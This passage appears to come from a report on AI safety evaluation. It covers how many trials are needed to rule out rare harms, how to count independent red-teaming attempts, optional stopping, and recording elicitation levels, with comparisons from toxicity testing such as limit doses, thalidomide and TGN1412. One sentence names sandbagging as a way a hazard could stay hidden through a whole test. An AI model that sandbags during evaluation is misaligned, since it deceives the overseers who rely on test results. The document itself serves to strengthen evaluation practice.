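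If a hazard is ten times rarer, the evaluator needs about ten times as many trials. Kaur compared these requirements with eight published evaluation suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. Seven were big enough to meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none was big enough for 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a dangerous model would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time.

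If N is the largest number of trials anyone can afford, the lowest rate at which a clean result can still meet the target is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

For 100,000 trials and a target of only halving the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify safety to that standard for a hazard rarer than this, and that evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular chemical or biological hazard is below the boundary, since nobody has good measurements of the rates. A clean result below the boundary still gives an upper bound, in this case about 3 in 100,000, but it does little to distinguish a model at the dangerous rate from one at half that rate.

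Teams can run far fewer than 100,000 trials of long agent tasks. If a team can do only 100 runs, the same formula gives a boundary of about 1.4%. Kaur argues that the way to get past this boundary is to improve detection, because a procedure that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply gets more evidence from each run.

Above the boundary, a null result can be surprisingly strong evidence. Suppose again that the dangerous rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 200. Zero harmful outputs on 520 prompts provide 3.78 bits of evidence for the acceptable rate. One harmful output would still provide 2.77 bits for it, because a model at the dangerous rate should have produced about five. This comparison applies when the team wants to know how often a model does something. If the team wants to know whether the model can do it at all, one reproduced success is strong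 evidence that it can, provided the grading is reliable.

Kaur acknowledges several limits to her analysis. The mathematics is elementary and dates back to 1983. She assumed the harm rates because published estimates are scarce, and the eight suites don't all measure the same thing. One tests whether models refuse too much, and another is a multiple-choice exam. Both q1 and q0 need estimates, and q0 is harder to estimate because it requires knowing how often the procedure raises a false alarm on an acceptable model. A team that has only an upper bound on q0 can use that bound, which will understate the evidence. The most important open question, in her view, is whether adaptive methods can find rare harms with fewer trials than her formula requires, which would move the boundary.

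### Counting independent trials

All these formulas need the number of independent trials, which is often much smaller than the number of prompts. Benchmark authors tend to write many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

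design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Putting 153 into the zero-success formula would raise the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate and wasn't meant for exact bounds. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between families. In this example, the model gives an upper bound of about 1.2%, so the rough method overcorrects, but its bound is still about twice the one that ignores families. Similarly, METR suggests that when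 tasks are combined into a score, a family's weight should grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks in it.

Fifty failures at one task put an upper bound on the success rate for that task only. To rule out a whole class of attacks, the team needs many different tasks, and the number of tasks may matter more than the number of runs. Repeated runs of the same task are still useful, since METR has found that results can vary widely even with an identical agent and prompt.

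Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt from this, but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users. In nine reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

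Adaptive red teaming reduces the number of trials most. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run only one trial, because all the prompts belong to one line of attack. To get a second trial, the team has to start again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

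By the zero-success formula, one failed campaign excludes only campaign success rates above 95%, and three exclude rates above 63%. A single campaign provided 3.17 bits of evidence in the earlier calculation mostly because the team knew that it would have found the hazard nine times out of ten. Without that knowledge, the team can infer very little from one failure.

Independence also fails when a single cause can spoil every trial. Suppose that, if the hazard is present, there is a 10% chance that something like a broken tool or sandbagging hides it throughout the test. The likelihood ratio then can't fall below 0.1, however many trials the team runs. A team that began at even odds can't get the probability of the hazard below about 9%.

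### Looking at the results more than once

Evaluators often decide how many trials to run as they go. In METR's protocol, a team that wants to show a model is below a danger threshold runs every task once and calculates a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, the team reruns all the tasks until the interval is entirely below it. If that never happens, the team treats the model as above the threshold. METR says the calculation must correct for early stopping, because each look at the results gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck.

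Suppose a team wants to exclude a success rate of 5% at 95% confidence. If it plans to check the results only once, 59 trials with no successes are enough. One success in 93 trials would also exclude that rate, as would two in 124, so a team that sees a success might decide to keep testing. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% has just under a 5% chance of meeting each condition on its own. But if the team checks all three in turn and stops as soon as one is met, the model has about a 9% chance of passing.

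A simple correction is to divide the permitted error among the planned looks. The chance of at least one false pass can't exceed the sum of the chances at each look, so a team planning three looks can allow 1.67% for each. The first look then requires 80 clean trials instead of 59. The extra 21 trials would cost about $210 at the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid for its cyber tasks.

A team can avoid the correction by fixing the number of trials in advance and agreeing that any success keeps the hazard open. Looking at the results after 30 trials then does no harm, since the team can't stop on a null result before completing all 59. But if the team reruns the test after a success, or discards the successful run as faulty without applying the same standard to the failures, it gives the model another chance to produce a null result. METR prefers average scores to a rule based on a single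 success partly because results that vary a lot from one evaluation to the next make it easier to rerun the test until the answer is convenient.

METR doesn't think that raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% usually matters much, because there is more uncertainty about whether the threshold is in the right place. But it says much higher confidence may be appropriate for capabilities with a high chance of causing a catastrophe.

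### A null result from the laboratory

A null result can also mean that a study found no significant difference between two groups, even though some people in both succeeded. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had this kind of result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

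Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taken alone, the main result is compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. They estimate that, at that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

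These chances of detection can serve as q1 in the likelihood ratio, with the usual 5% false-positive rate as q0. For a doubling of the odds, the absence of a significant difference gives a ratio of 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, which is slightly more than half a bit of evidence against it. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.28, or 1.8 bits. This calculation ignores that the AI group did slightly worse, so the full data are somewhat stronger evidence against a benefit on the main endpoint. Even so, a team that had seriously expected AI to double the odds would have little reason to change its mind.

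Other results from the trial suggest that AI may help. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% for growing cells, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability of some benefit. The earlier interval also ends at 2.62, but it comes from a different calculation. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

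The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from those models, but it doesn't exclude a sizeable one. Reporting only that AI made "no significant difference" would hide this. The interval also doesn't cover what better elicitation might achieve. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, or what people could do with models that have extra tools and software built around them.

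### The same arithmetic at another elicitation level

The upper bound applies only to the elicitation level at which evaluators ran the trials, however many they run. On The Last Ones, for example, 1,000 failed attempts capped at 10 million tokens would give an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound could be correct for that budget even though Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens.

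For the same reason, evaluators can't add up trials from different elicitation levels. Fifty failures with a basic scaffold and nine with a better one don't count as 59 trials of the better one. The nine trials exclude only success rates above 28%.

In Kaur's general version of the problem, a model might produce harm only on a kind of prompt that almost never appears in the test but is common in use. Any number of clean test results would then be compatible with a harm rate in use close to 100%. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a further assumption connecting the test to the conditions of use. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* reaches a similar conclusion about levels of danger. It models the chance of failing to notice that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold as e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's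 true level. If no test is sensitive in that range, S is zero and the tests are certain to miss the crossing, however many trials the evaluator runs at lower levels.

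## How toxicity testing decides that a clean result at the top dose is enough

Toxicologists often stop testing after a clean result in ten animals, and sometimes after as few as three. Statistically, a clean result in so few animals rules out very little. The written rules allow them to stop because the animals receive far more of the substance than people are likely to take in, so most of the reassurance comes from the size of the dose. That reassurance disappears if the dose was too low, or if the animals could not have shown the harm at any dose.

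### The acute limit test

An acute oral toxicity test checks for harm soon after an animal swallows a substance. The usual measure is the LD50, the single dose that would kill half the animals. Laboratories conventionally estimate it by giving increasing doses to several groups of animals. A limit test instead uses one high dose, called the limit dose.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out the procedure in its rules for industrial chemicals, at section 799.9110 of the 2007 edition:

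1. The laboratory takes five male and five female rodents, preferably young adult rats, and withholds their food overnight.
2. Technicians give each animal at least 2,000 mg of the substance per kilogram of body weight through a stomach tube.
3. They examine the animals at least once a day, usually for at least 14 days, because some poisons kill slowly.
4. At the end they kill the survivors and examine the organs.
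5. If the substance has killed none of the animals, it needs no further testing for acute oral toxicity. If it has killed any, the laboratory may need to study it further.

The permission to stop covers only acute oral toxicity. The same substance may still need tests for skin exposure, cancer or the effects of small daily doses. The EPA says the acute test is usually the first step in an assessment.

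If all ten animals survive a dose of 2,000 mg/kg, the death rate at that dose could still be as high as about 26%, by the formula for zero successes. That result alone would not show that a substance is safe. It is useful because hardly anyone takes that much. A 70 kg adult would have to swallow 140 grams.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines laboratories use worldwide, allows an even smaller test. Under its *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), or Guideline 425, technicians give 2,000 mg/kg to one animal, normally a female rat. If it dies, they abandon the limit test and run the main test, which estimates the LD50 by raising or lowering the dose after each animal. If it survives, they treat four more, one at a time. If at least three of the five survive, the laboratory reports an LD50 above 2,000 mg/kg. If three die, it runs the main test.

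A substance can therefore pass even though it has killed two animals out of five. If p is the chance that the dose kills an animal, the chance of passing is

(1 − p) × [(1 − p)^4 + 4p(1 − p)^3 + 6p²(1 − p)²]

The first factor is the chance that the first animal survives, and the bracket is the chance that no more than two of the other four die. The table compares this with the EPA's requirement that all ten survive.

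| True death rate at the limit dose | Chance that all ten survive (EPA) | Chance of passing with five (OECD) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 90% |
| 26% | 5% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 77% | less than 0.1% | 5% |

At 95% confidence, an OECD pass excludes only death rates above about 77%. The OECD says it deliberately biased the procedure towards safety. If the guideline required only that at least three of five animals survive, a substance with an LD50 of exactly 2,000 mg/kg would pass half the time. Sending the substance to the main test whenever the first animal dies cuts that to 34%. The OECD also says that any limit test becomes less reliable as the true LD50 gets closer to the limit dose.

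The OECD also recommends the limit test mainly for substances that the experimenter already has reason to think are nontoxic, for example because similar compounds are. If little is known about a substance, or if it is likely to be toxic, the laboratory should run the main test. This makes sense because a pass with five animals is weak evidence. A harmless substance would always pass, but one with an LD50 right at the limit dose would pass about a third of the time, so a pass divides the odds of having such a substance rather than a harmless one by only about three. That may be enough if the odds were already low. The EPA allows a limit test even when data on related chemicals are inadequate, but its test uses twice as many animals, and a substance passes only if none of them die.

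### From the limit dose down to real exposure

To get from a possible 26% death rate at 2,000 mg/kg to a judgement about ordinary exposure, toxicologists need some idea of how quickly the risk falls as the dose falls. Guideline 425 uses a standard model for this in its main test:

P(death at dose d) = F[(log d − log LD50) / σ]

F is the cumulative normal distribution, the logarithms are to base 10, and σ measures how much the tolerated dose varies between animals. The guideline uses σ = 0.5 unless there is a better estimate.

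Suppose the true death rate at 2,000 mg/kg is 26%, the highest rate consistent with ten survivors. With σ = 0.5, the model predicts a death rate of about 0.4% at 200 mg/kg and about two in a million at 20 mg/kg. Lowering the dose by a factor of 100 reduces the possible risk far more than any affordable increase in the number of animals. Establishing an upper bound of two in a million from the survivor count alone would take about 1.5 million animals.

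The calculation depends heavily on σ. If animals vary twice as much (σ = 1), the predicted death rate at 20 mg/kg is 0.4%, roughly 2,000 times higher. Ten survivors at one dose provide no information about σ, so toxicologists have to estimate it from data on other substances or assume it. The model also describes rats, and people may be more sensitive.

For substances that people take in every day, regulators deal with these uncertainties by applying a safety factor. They start from the highest dose that caused no adverse effect and usually divide it by 100 (OECD, *Guidance Notes for Analysis and Evaluation of Repeat-Dose Toxicity Studies*, 2000). A factor of 10 allows for differences between animals and people, and another for differences among people. The total can range from 10, when there are good human data, to 5,000, when the evidence is poor or the possible harm calls for extra caution.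 According to the guidance, nobody can prove that a chemical has no toxic effect at all, so regulators set a daily intake that appears to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime.

Some substances need a higher limit dose. Under the EPA's rule, a pesticide that passes at 2,000 mg/kg may still have to carry precautionary statements unless data show that its LD50 is above 5,000 mg/kg. The OECD discourages tests at 5,000 mg/kg because of the animal suffering they cause. It allows them only in exceptional cases, when specific regulatory needs justify the test and the result is likely to matter directly for protecting health or the environment. The 2,000 to 5,000 mg/kg range corresponds to the mildest category in the international system for labelling chemicals, which covers substances that may still endanger vulnerable people. A 15 kg child would reach 2,000 mg/kg by swallowing 30 grams, which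 could plausibly happen with a garden product.

In the 5,000 mg/kg version, the laboratory can stop after three animals if all three survive. This uses fewer animals without making the test easier to pass, because three survivors are enough to pass in both versions.

Death is also a crude sign of harm. The OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), a different guideline known as the fixed dose procedure, has technicians look for clear signs of poisoning at 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg and avoid doses they expect to be lethal. Its limit test gives 2,000 mg/kg to one animal and then to four more. Finding no signs of poisoning in the five animals is more informative than finding only that they survived, because a poison usually makes animals visibly ill at doses well below those that kill them.

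### Why long studies need a strong top dose

Toxicologists use longer studies to look for harm that builds up with repeated exposure. The studies typically last 28 days, 90 days, a year, or, when the concern is cancer, most of a rodent's life. The groups are still small. The OECD's *Chronic Toxicity Studies* (2018) specifies at least 20 rodents of each sex at each dose, normally for 12 months. Zero affected animals out of 20 leaves an upper bound of 14% on the true rate, yet regulators care about harms that affect one person in a thousand or fewer.

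A strong dose partly makes up for the small sample. Suppose a substance harms one animal in 1,000 at the dose people receive. A group of 20 would have only a 2% chance of including an affected animal. If the dose rises tenfold and the risk follows the same curve as before, with σ = 0.5, about 14% of animals will be affected and that chance rises to 95%. To get the same chance at the human dose, the laboratory would need about 3,000 animals. In practice it needs more than one affected animal, because untreated rats also develop tumours and organ damage, so it has to show that the treated rats fare worse.

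The dose can also be too strong. Guidance from the OECD (2011) on long-term studies says that a protocol should make the test as sensitive as possible without significantly harming the accuracy or interpretability of the results. Animals that die early of poisoning don't live long enough to develop cancer. The OECD's repeat-dose guidance gives several signs that a top dose has gone too far:

- the animals weigh more than 10–12% less than untreated ones;
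- the substance makes up more than 5% of their food, which can unbalance their diet;
- the dose causes effects severe enough to shorten the study or compromise its results; or
- in a cancer study, it significantly changes survival for reasons other than tumours.

Toxicologists also want evidence that the dose was strong enough. The chronic toxicity guideline says that the highest dose should normally produce some evidence of toxicity, such as a reduction of about 10% in weight gain. For medicines, the European Medicines Agency's *Dose Selection for Carcinogenicity Studies of Pharmaceuticals* (2008) similarly defines the maximum tolerated dose as the one that researchers predict, from a preliminary 90-day study, will have a minimum toxic effect over the course of the main study. It is the European edition of a guideline from the ICH, where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards.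 Slower weight gain is a useful sign because it shows that the substance got into the animals and affected them. If they then develop no tumours, the researchers can at least rule out that the dose was too weak to have any effect.

A substance may be so mild that no practical dose produces a sign of toxicity, so the guidelines set a limit of 1,000 mg/kg a day for studies of 28 days, 90 days and a year. Under the European Union's *Repeated Dose (28 Days) Toxicity (Oral)* (1996), a laboratory can skip the usual three dose levels if one group at that dose or higher shows no toxic effects and data on structurally related substances give no reason to expect any. The data on related substances provide a reason to expect a clean result before the test begins. The limit doesn't apply when human exposure calls for a higher dose, which prevents a laboratory from treating 1,000 mg/kg as high when people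 may take in a comparable amount.

### When a clean study is inconclusive

If the top dose caused no effects but was well below the limit dose, the study doesn't settle whether the substance is hazardous. The substance may be harmless, or the laboratory may not have used enough of it.

Past cancer tests show how often the second explanation might be right. When the ICH chose a limit dose for medicines, it reviewed a US Food and Drug Administration database of nearly 900 carcinogenicity tests. Only about 20 of them included doses of 1,000 mg/kg or more. About 10 of those found a carcinogenic response, and in seven cases the response appeared only at 1,000 mg/kg or above. Those seven studies would have found no carcinogenic response if the laboratories had stopped at 500 mg/kg.

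The ICH therefore raised the limit for medicines from 1,000 to 1,500 mg/kg a day. It said the aim was to eliminate the risk of missing a carcinogen because of the lower limit, but seven studies are too few to support that claim, and the guideline doesn't report how many of the seven would have been positive by 1,500. The ICH did check the old limit against known positive cases before changing it, much as evaluators use a positive control to check a test procedure.

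Even a dose of 1,500 mg/kg isn't always enough, because too little of the drug may reach the animals' blood. The European Medicines Agency says that rodents given this dose should have at least ten times the drug exposure of patients. If they don't, researchers should try to increase the exposure or reconsider whether they are using the right animal.

A clean study at a low top dose can still be useful. If the highest dose tested was 50 mg/kg a day and it caused no adverse effect, regulators can divide 50 by 100 and permit 0.5 mg/kg a day. They don't need to know whether 500 mg/kg would have been harmful, as long as somebody can keep people's exposure within the permitted limit. A null result from a weak test can therefore support a narrow permission, but not a claim that the substance has no toxic effects.

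### Choosing a margin for medicines

Researchers usually know how much of a medicine reaches a patient's blood, so they can compare animals and people directly. They measure the area under the curve, or AUC, which combines the drug's concentration in the blood with how long it stays there. One way to justify a top dose is to show that the rodents' AUC is at least 25 times the patients'.

The ICH wanted a ratio of animal to human exposure that would provide an adequate safety margin, detect known or probable human carcinogens, and be achievable for a reasonable proportion of drugs. It began with 35 rat studies at the maximum tolerated dose. In about a third of them, the rats had no more drug in their blood than patients did, and in another third they had between one and ten times as much. The highest dose animals can tolerate may therefore provide no margin over human exposure. Only about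 a quarter of the drugs in the database reached a ratio of 25.

The committee then looked at medicines that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed as known or probable human carcinogens and that had caused tumours in rats. For phenacetin, a painkiller, tumours seemed to appear at an exposure ratio of at least 15. Most of the other drugs lacked good blood measurements, so the committee compared doses adjusted for body surface area. It estimated that a ratio of 10 or more would have identified them. A ratio of 25 was well above both figures.

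For this check, the committee used only drugs that had already caused tumours in rats. The results show how high the dose must be when rats can respond to a carcinogen. They don't cover drugs that cause cancer in people but not in rats, for which a ratio of 25 might be no better than a ratio of 1. The guideline calls the figure of 25 pragmatic and says there is still no validated scientific basis for using blood levels to compare cancer risk between animals and people.

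The 1,500 mg/kg limit is linked to the same ratio. A given dose per kilogram usually produces a lower exposure in a rat than in a person, so the committee converted doses to body surface area, using factors of about 6.5 for rats and 40 for people:

25 × 40 / 6.5 ≈ 150

A rat therefore needs about 150 times the human dose per kilogram to have 25 times the exposure. Dividing the limit dose of 1,500 mg/kg by 150 gives 10 mg/kg, or about 500 mg a day for a person. The limit dose applies only to medicines that people take at 500 mg a day or less. For medicines with larger daily doses, researchers can test up to the highest feasible dose.

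There is also a good practical reason to stop at 25 times the human exposure. The regulators agreed that tumours that appear in rodents only above that level probably don't reflect a relevant risk to people, so a test at 50 times couldn't change their decision.

### Capping the dose where the body saturates

Toxicologists disagree about whether the top dose should stay below the point at which an animal's body can no longer process the substance normally. Supporters of this limit call that point the kinetically derived maximum dose.

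The dispute mainly concerns elimination. Enzymes that break down a substance have a maximum speed, so they fall behind as the dose rises. In the standard model, they remove it at a rate of

Vmax × C / (Km + C)

where C is the concentration in the body, Vmax is the maximum rate, and Km is the concentration at which the enzymes work at half that rate. If an animal takes in the substance at a steady rate R, the concentration settles at

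C = Km × R / (Vmax − R)

When R is half of Vmax, the concentration equals Km. When R is 90% of Vmax, the concentration is nine times Km. Raising the dose by 80% therefore exposes the animal's tissues to nine times as much of the substance.

Supporters argue that harm at such doses can be an artefact of overloading the animal's body. The OECD's repeat-dose guidance partly supports this view, warning that doses which overwhelm normal metabolism, detoxification or excretion can make results hard to interpret or lead to inappropriate conclusions. Carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, is an example. The liver turns it into highly reactive fragments that damage cell membranes. As the OECD's 2011 guidance explains, natural antioxidants can stop the reaction, but the damage gets worse once they run out. Results from animals that have used up their antioxidants may therefore be a poor guide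 to the effects on people who never use up theirs. A lower top dose also spares animals some suffering.

Opponents worry about what a capped study will miss. *Recommendations on dose level selection for repeat dose toxicity studies* cites a 2020 paper by Heringa and colleagues, who argue that choosing top doses this way makes it harder to assess hazards and manage risks. The concentration in the formula rises along a smooth curve with no kink, so any single cut-off is partly a matter of judgement. People also differ in how fast they break a substance down, and someone with liver disease may reach saturation at a dose that others handle easily. Most importantly, a lower top dose removes the extra sensitivity meant to make up for having only 20 animals in a group.

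The chronic toxicity guideline lists saturation among the points to consider when choosing doses but doesn't make it a ceiling. The ICH guideline allows saturation of absorption as a basis for the top dose of a medicine. Once the gut can't absorb any more, a higher dose passes straight through the animal and tests nothing further. When elimination is saturated, however, a higher dose does increase exposure, and by more than expected. Under the guideline, researchers should then take saturation into account when they choose the middle and low doses. If harm appears only above saturation, researchers will see this in the lower-dose results, and regulators can discount the harm if human exposure is far below that level.

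Testing at higher doses seems better than capping the dose when the question is whether a hazard exists, because toxicologists can't interpret an effect that only appears at doses they never tested. A cap is easier to defend when the only question is whether a known exposure is safe, and the people with the highest exposure and slowest metabolism are still well below saturation. In either case, any report of a clean result at a capped dose should state the cap.

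### When a clean short study replaces a longer one

A clean 28-day study doesn't show that a 90-day study would also be clean, since a substance can accumulate or cause harm slowly. REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, still lets companies skip the 90-day study in some cases. Annex IX, which applies to substances that a company makes or imports at 100 tonnes a year or more, contains the requirement and lists the exceptions in its second column.

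One exception covers substances with no evidence of toxicity in a 28-day limit test, but only if they are also unreactive, insoluble and impossible to inhale, and there is no evidence that the body absorbs them. Under the law, the case for this exception is particularly strong when human exposure is limited.

These conditions give a physical reason to expect the clean result to continue. A substance that doesn't react, dissolve or enter the body has little opportunity to cause harm on day 29 or day 90. Without them, a company would be assuming that nothing new happens after the test ends. The law thus requires an explanation of the null result that also applies to circumstances nobody tested.

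Lack of absorption counts in the company's favour here, whereas in a cancer study of a medicine it can make a clean result worthless. Rats are a fair test of what people will experience if neither absorbs the substance. But if patients absorb a drug well and rats barely do, the study is a much weaker test than the nominal dose suggests. An evaluator who finds no effect needs to know why, because the same explanation can support the null result in one case and undermine it in another.

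### A margin in place of a positive control

Drug regulators also allow a large exposure margin to replace a positive control in some studies of heart rhythm. Some medicines lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, as measured on an electrocardiogram. A longer interval can lead to an occasionally fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. ICH guideline E14 (2005) describes how companies should test for QT lengthening in people.

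In the standard study, volunteers receive the new drug, a placebo and a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. The result is negative if the upper confidence limit for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. The study needs the control because noisy data or poor measurements can easily hide such small changes.

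Since a 2015 revision, companies have been able to model how the QT interval changes with the drug's concentration in the blood instead. They don't need a separate positive control if they have data at a sufficiently high multiple of patients' exposure. In practice, regulators have generally looked for about twice the highest exposure expected in patients, including those whose exposure is raised by other medicines or by kidney or liver disease.

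A higher exposure should make any real effect larger and easier to detect. If the effect is proportional to concentration, a drug that adds 10 milliseconds at the highest exposure in patients will add 20 at twice that exposure. A study somewhat too insensitive to detect the 10-millisecond effect could still detect the 20-millisecond one, so the exposure margin partly substitutes for the positive control.

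A large exposure margin can't fully replace a positive control such as moxifloxacin. If a faulty method of reading the electrocardiograms hid every change, doubling the exposure wouldn't help, but moxifloxacin would reveal the fault. More generally, suppose a test system is s times as sensitive as patients are, and researchers use M times the patients' exposure. If the effect grows in proportion to exposure, the test is at least as demanding as real use only when M × s is at least 1, which is impossible if s is zero. A margin of 25 makes up for a test with only 4% of the patients' sensitivity.

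### Animals that could not show the harm

Thalidomide was close to this situation. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The company's researchers had been unable to find a dose that killed mice, and it promoted the drug as exceptionally safe. Grünenthal withdrew it from the West German market in November 1961. Worldwide, the drug caused severe malformations, most famously shortened or missing limbs, in more than 10,000 babies.

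Thalidomide would probably have passed a modern acute limit test, and correctly so, because a single dose is not very poisonous to adults. But the test would not have detected the damage the drug went on to cause in developing fetuses. The company had not tested for that damage, and raising the dose in animals that weren't pregnant could not have revealed it.

Testing pregnant mice might not have been enough either. After the disaster, researchers found that thalidomide caused the typical limb defects in rabbits and monkeys but generally not in mice and rats. Much of the explanation came decades later. In 2010, a Japanese team showed that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. In 2018, two groups reported that in human cells the drug causes the destruction of SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs. This reaction does the damage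 in people, but small differences in the mouse versions of cereblon and SALL4 prevent it in mice, even at higher doses.

TGN1412 is an even clearer warning about relying on a margin, because its developers had good reason to think the species they tested it in was suitable. The German company TeGenero designed this antibody to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, which help direct the immune system. It binds to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells. TeGenero chose cynomolgus monkeys partly because the antibody binds equally well to monkey and human CD28. The monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks.

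The first dose for people was 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times lower than the monkeys' dose. TeGenero had adjusted the monkeys' dose for body size, which gave a human equivalent of about 16 mg/kg, and then divided that by a safety factor of 160. This was cautious by the usual rules, which called for a factor of at least 10.

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received the drug TGN1412 at Northwick Park Hospital in London, a few minutes apart. Within about an hour and a half, their bodies began a massive release of cytokines, the signalling molecules that immune cells use to trigger inflammation. All six became critically ill with multiple organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

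Researchers at the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control later traced the difference to effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has had before. In people, many of these cells carry CD28, and the antibody made them release cytokines. In cynomolgus monkeys, these cells have lost CD28, so the antibody had nothing to bind to on them. In the earlier formula, M was 500 and s was close to zero. Testing the monkeys at 5,000 times the human dose would have produced another clean result and made the antibody look even safer.

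Tests on human blood cells before the trial had not revealed the danger either. In those tests, the antibody floated freely in the liquid and had little effect. When researchers fixed it to a plastic surface after the disaster, the same cells released large amounts of cytokines, with no increase in dose.

Species differences can also make a substance look more dangerous to people than it is. Thiamethoxam, an insecticide, caused liver tumours in mice but not in rats, even when the rats ate food containing 3,000 parts per million of it throughout their lives. The OECD's 2011 guidance describes how researchers traced the tumours to two of the products that the mouse liver makes from the insecticide. Rats and people make too little of these products to start the damage. The clean result in rats was therefore relevant to people, and the researchers could trust it because they had measured the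 liver chemistry separately.

After the 2006 TGN1412 trial, an expert group appointed by the British government recommended that researchers no longer base the first human dose of such drugs only on the highest dose that animals tolerate. They should also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, using human cells where possible. The 0.1 mg/kg given to the TGN1412 volunteers was far above that level, since it would have occupied about 90% of the CD28 molecules on their T cells. When another company took up the antibody several years later, its first volunteers received a thousandth of that dose, and none suffered the same reaction.

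## Judging whether the strongest elicitation tried was strong enough

Elicitation levels can't be ranked on a single scale the way doses can. One team might give a model 100 million tokens and a basic scaffold, while another gives it 5 million tokens, better software and a week of training on similar tasks. Neither level is higher overall. One setup is clearly stronger than another only if it is at least as strong in every respect, and few pairs of real setups meet that condition. A team's highest level is usually the highest in one or two respects and may be quite low in others.

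More elicitation can lower a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues found that models answering a set of hard medical questions sometimes reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Recording the level

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often keep their methods private, so a harmless test is a better example of what to record. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested five models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). To solve one, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the reasoning. The last column summarises the setup, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in full in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

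| Dimension | What to record | The Erdős run |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per attempt | Limits on tokens, money and time, and which one ended the failed runs | $300 or 72 hours; GPT-6 Astra's failed runs hit the money limit |
| Attempts | Separate runs of each task, and answers allowed within a run | One run per problem; the model could revise its proof until the budget ran out |
| Feedback | What the model learns about whether it is succeeding | Lean's own checks |
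| Tools and memory | Software, reference material, internet access, and how the scaffold handles a long history | Lean, Python, algebra software, 476,000 mathematics papers and a persistent memory; no internet |
| Expert help | Who guided the model, and for how long | None during a run |
| Training | Whether anyone removed refusals or fine-tuned the model, and on what | None reported |

The elicitation level was high for computation, feedback and tools, but low in other respects because the model got one attempt, no mathematician to suggest an approach, and no special training. Readers who saw only the $300 limit would have to guess the other conditions.

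Feedback deserves its own row because it can change how much the other resources help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they weren't. The hazard determines which condition is the fair test. A hacker finds out at once whether a stolen password works, whereas someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step has failed.

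### Whether performance was still rising

Once the record is complete, evaluators can check whether performance was still improving at the largest budget they tested. If it was, a larger budget would probably have raised the score again. AISI treats such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

McFadyen and colleagues draw the curve by recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded in each run. The height of the curve at any token budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget, so one set of long runs also gives the results for every smaller budget. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, which may not be true if it can see its remaining budget and pace itself.

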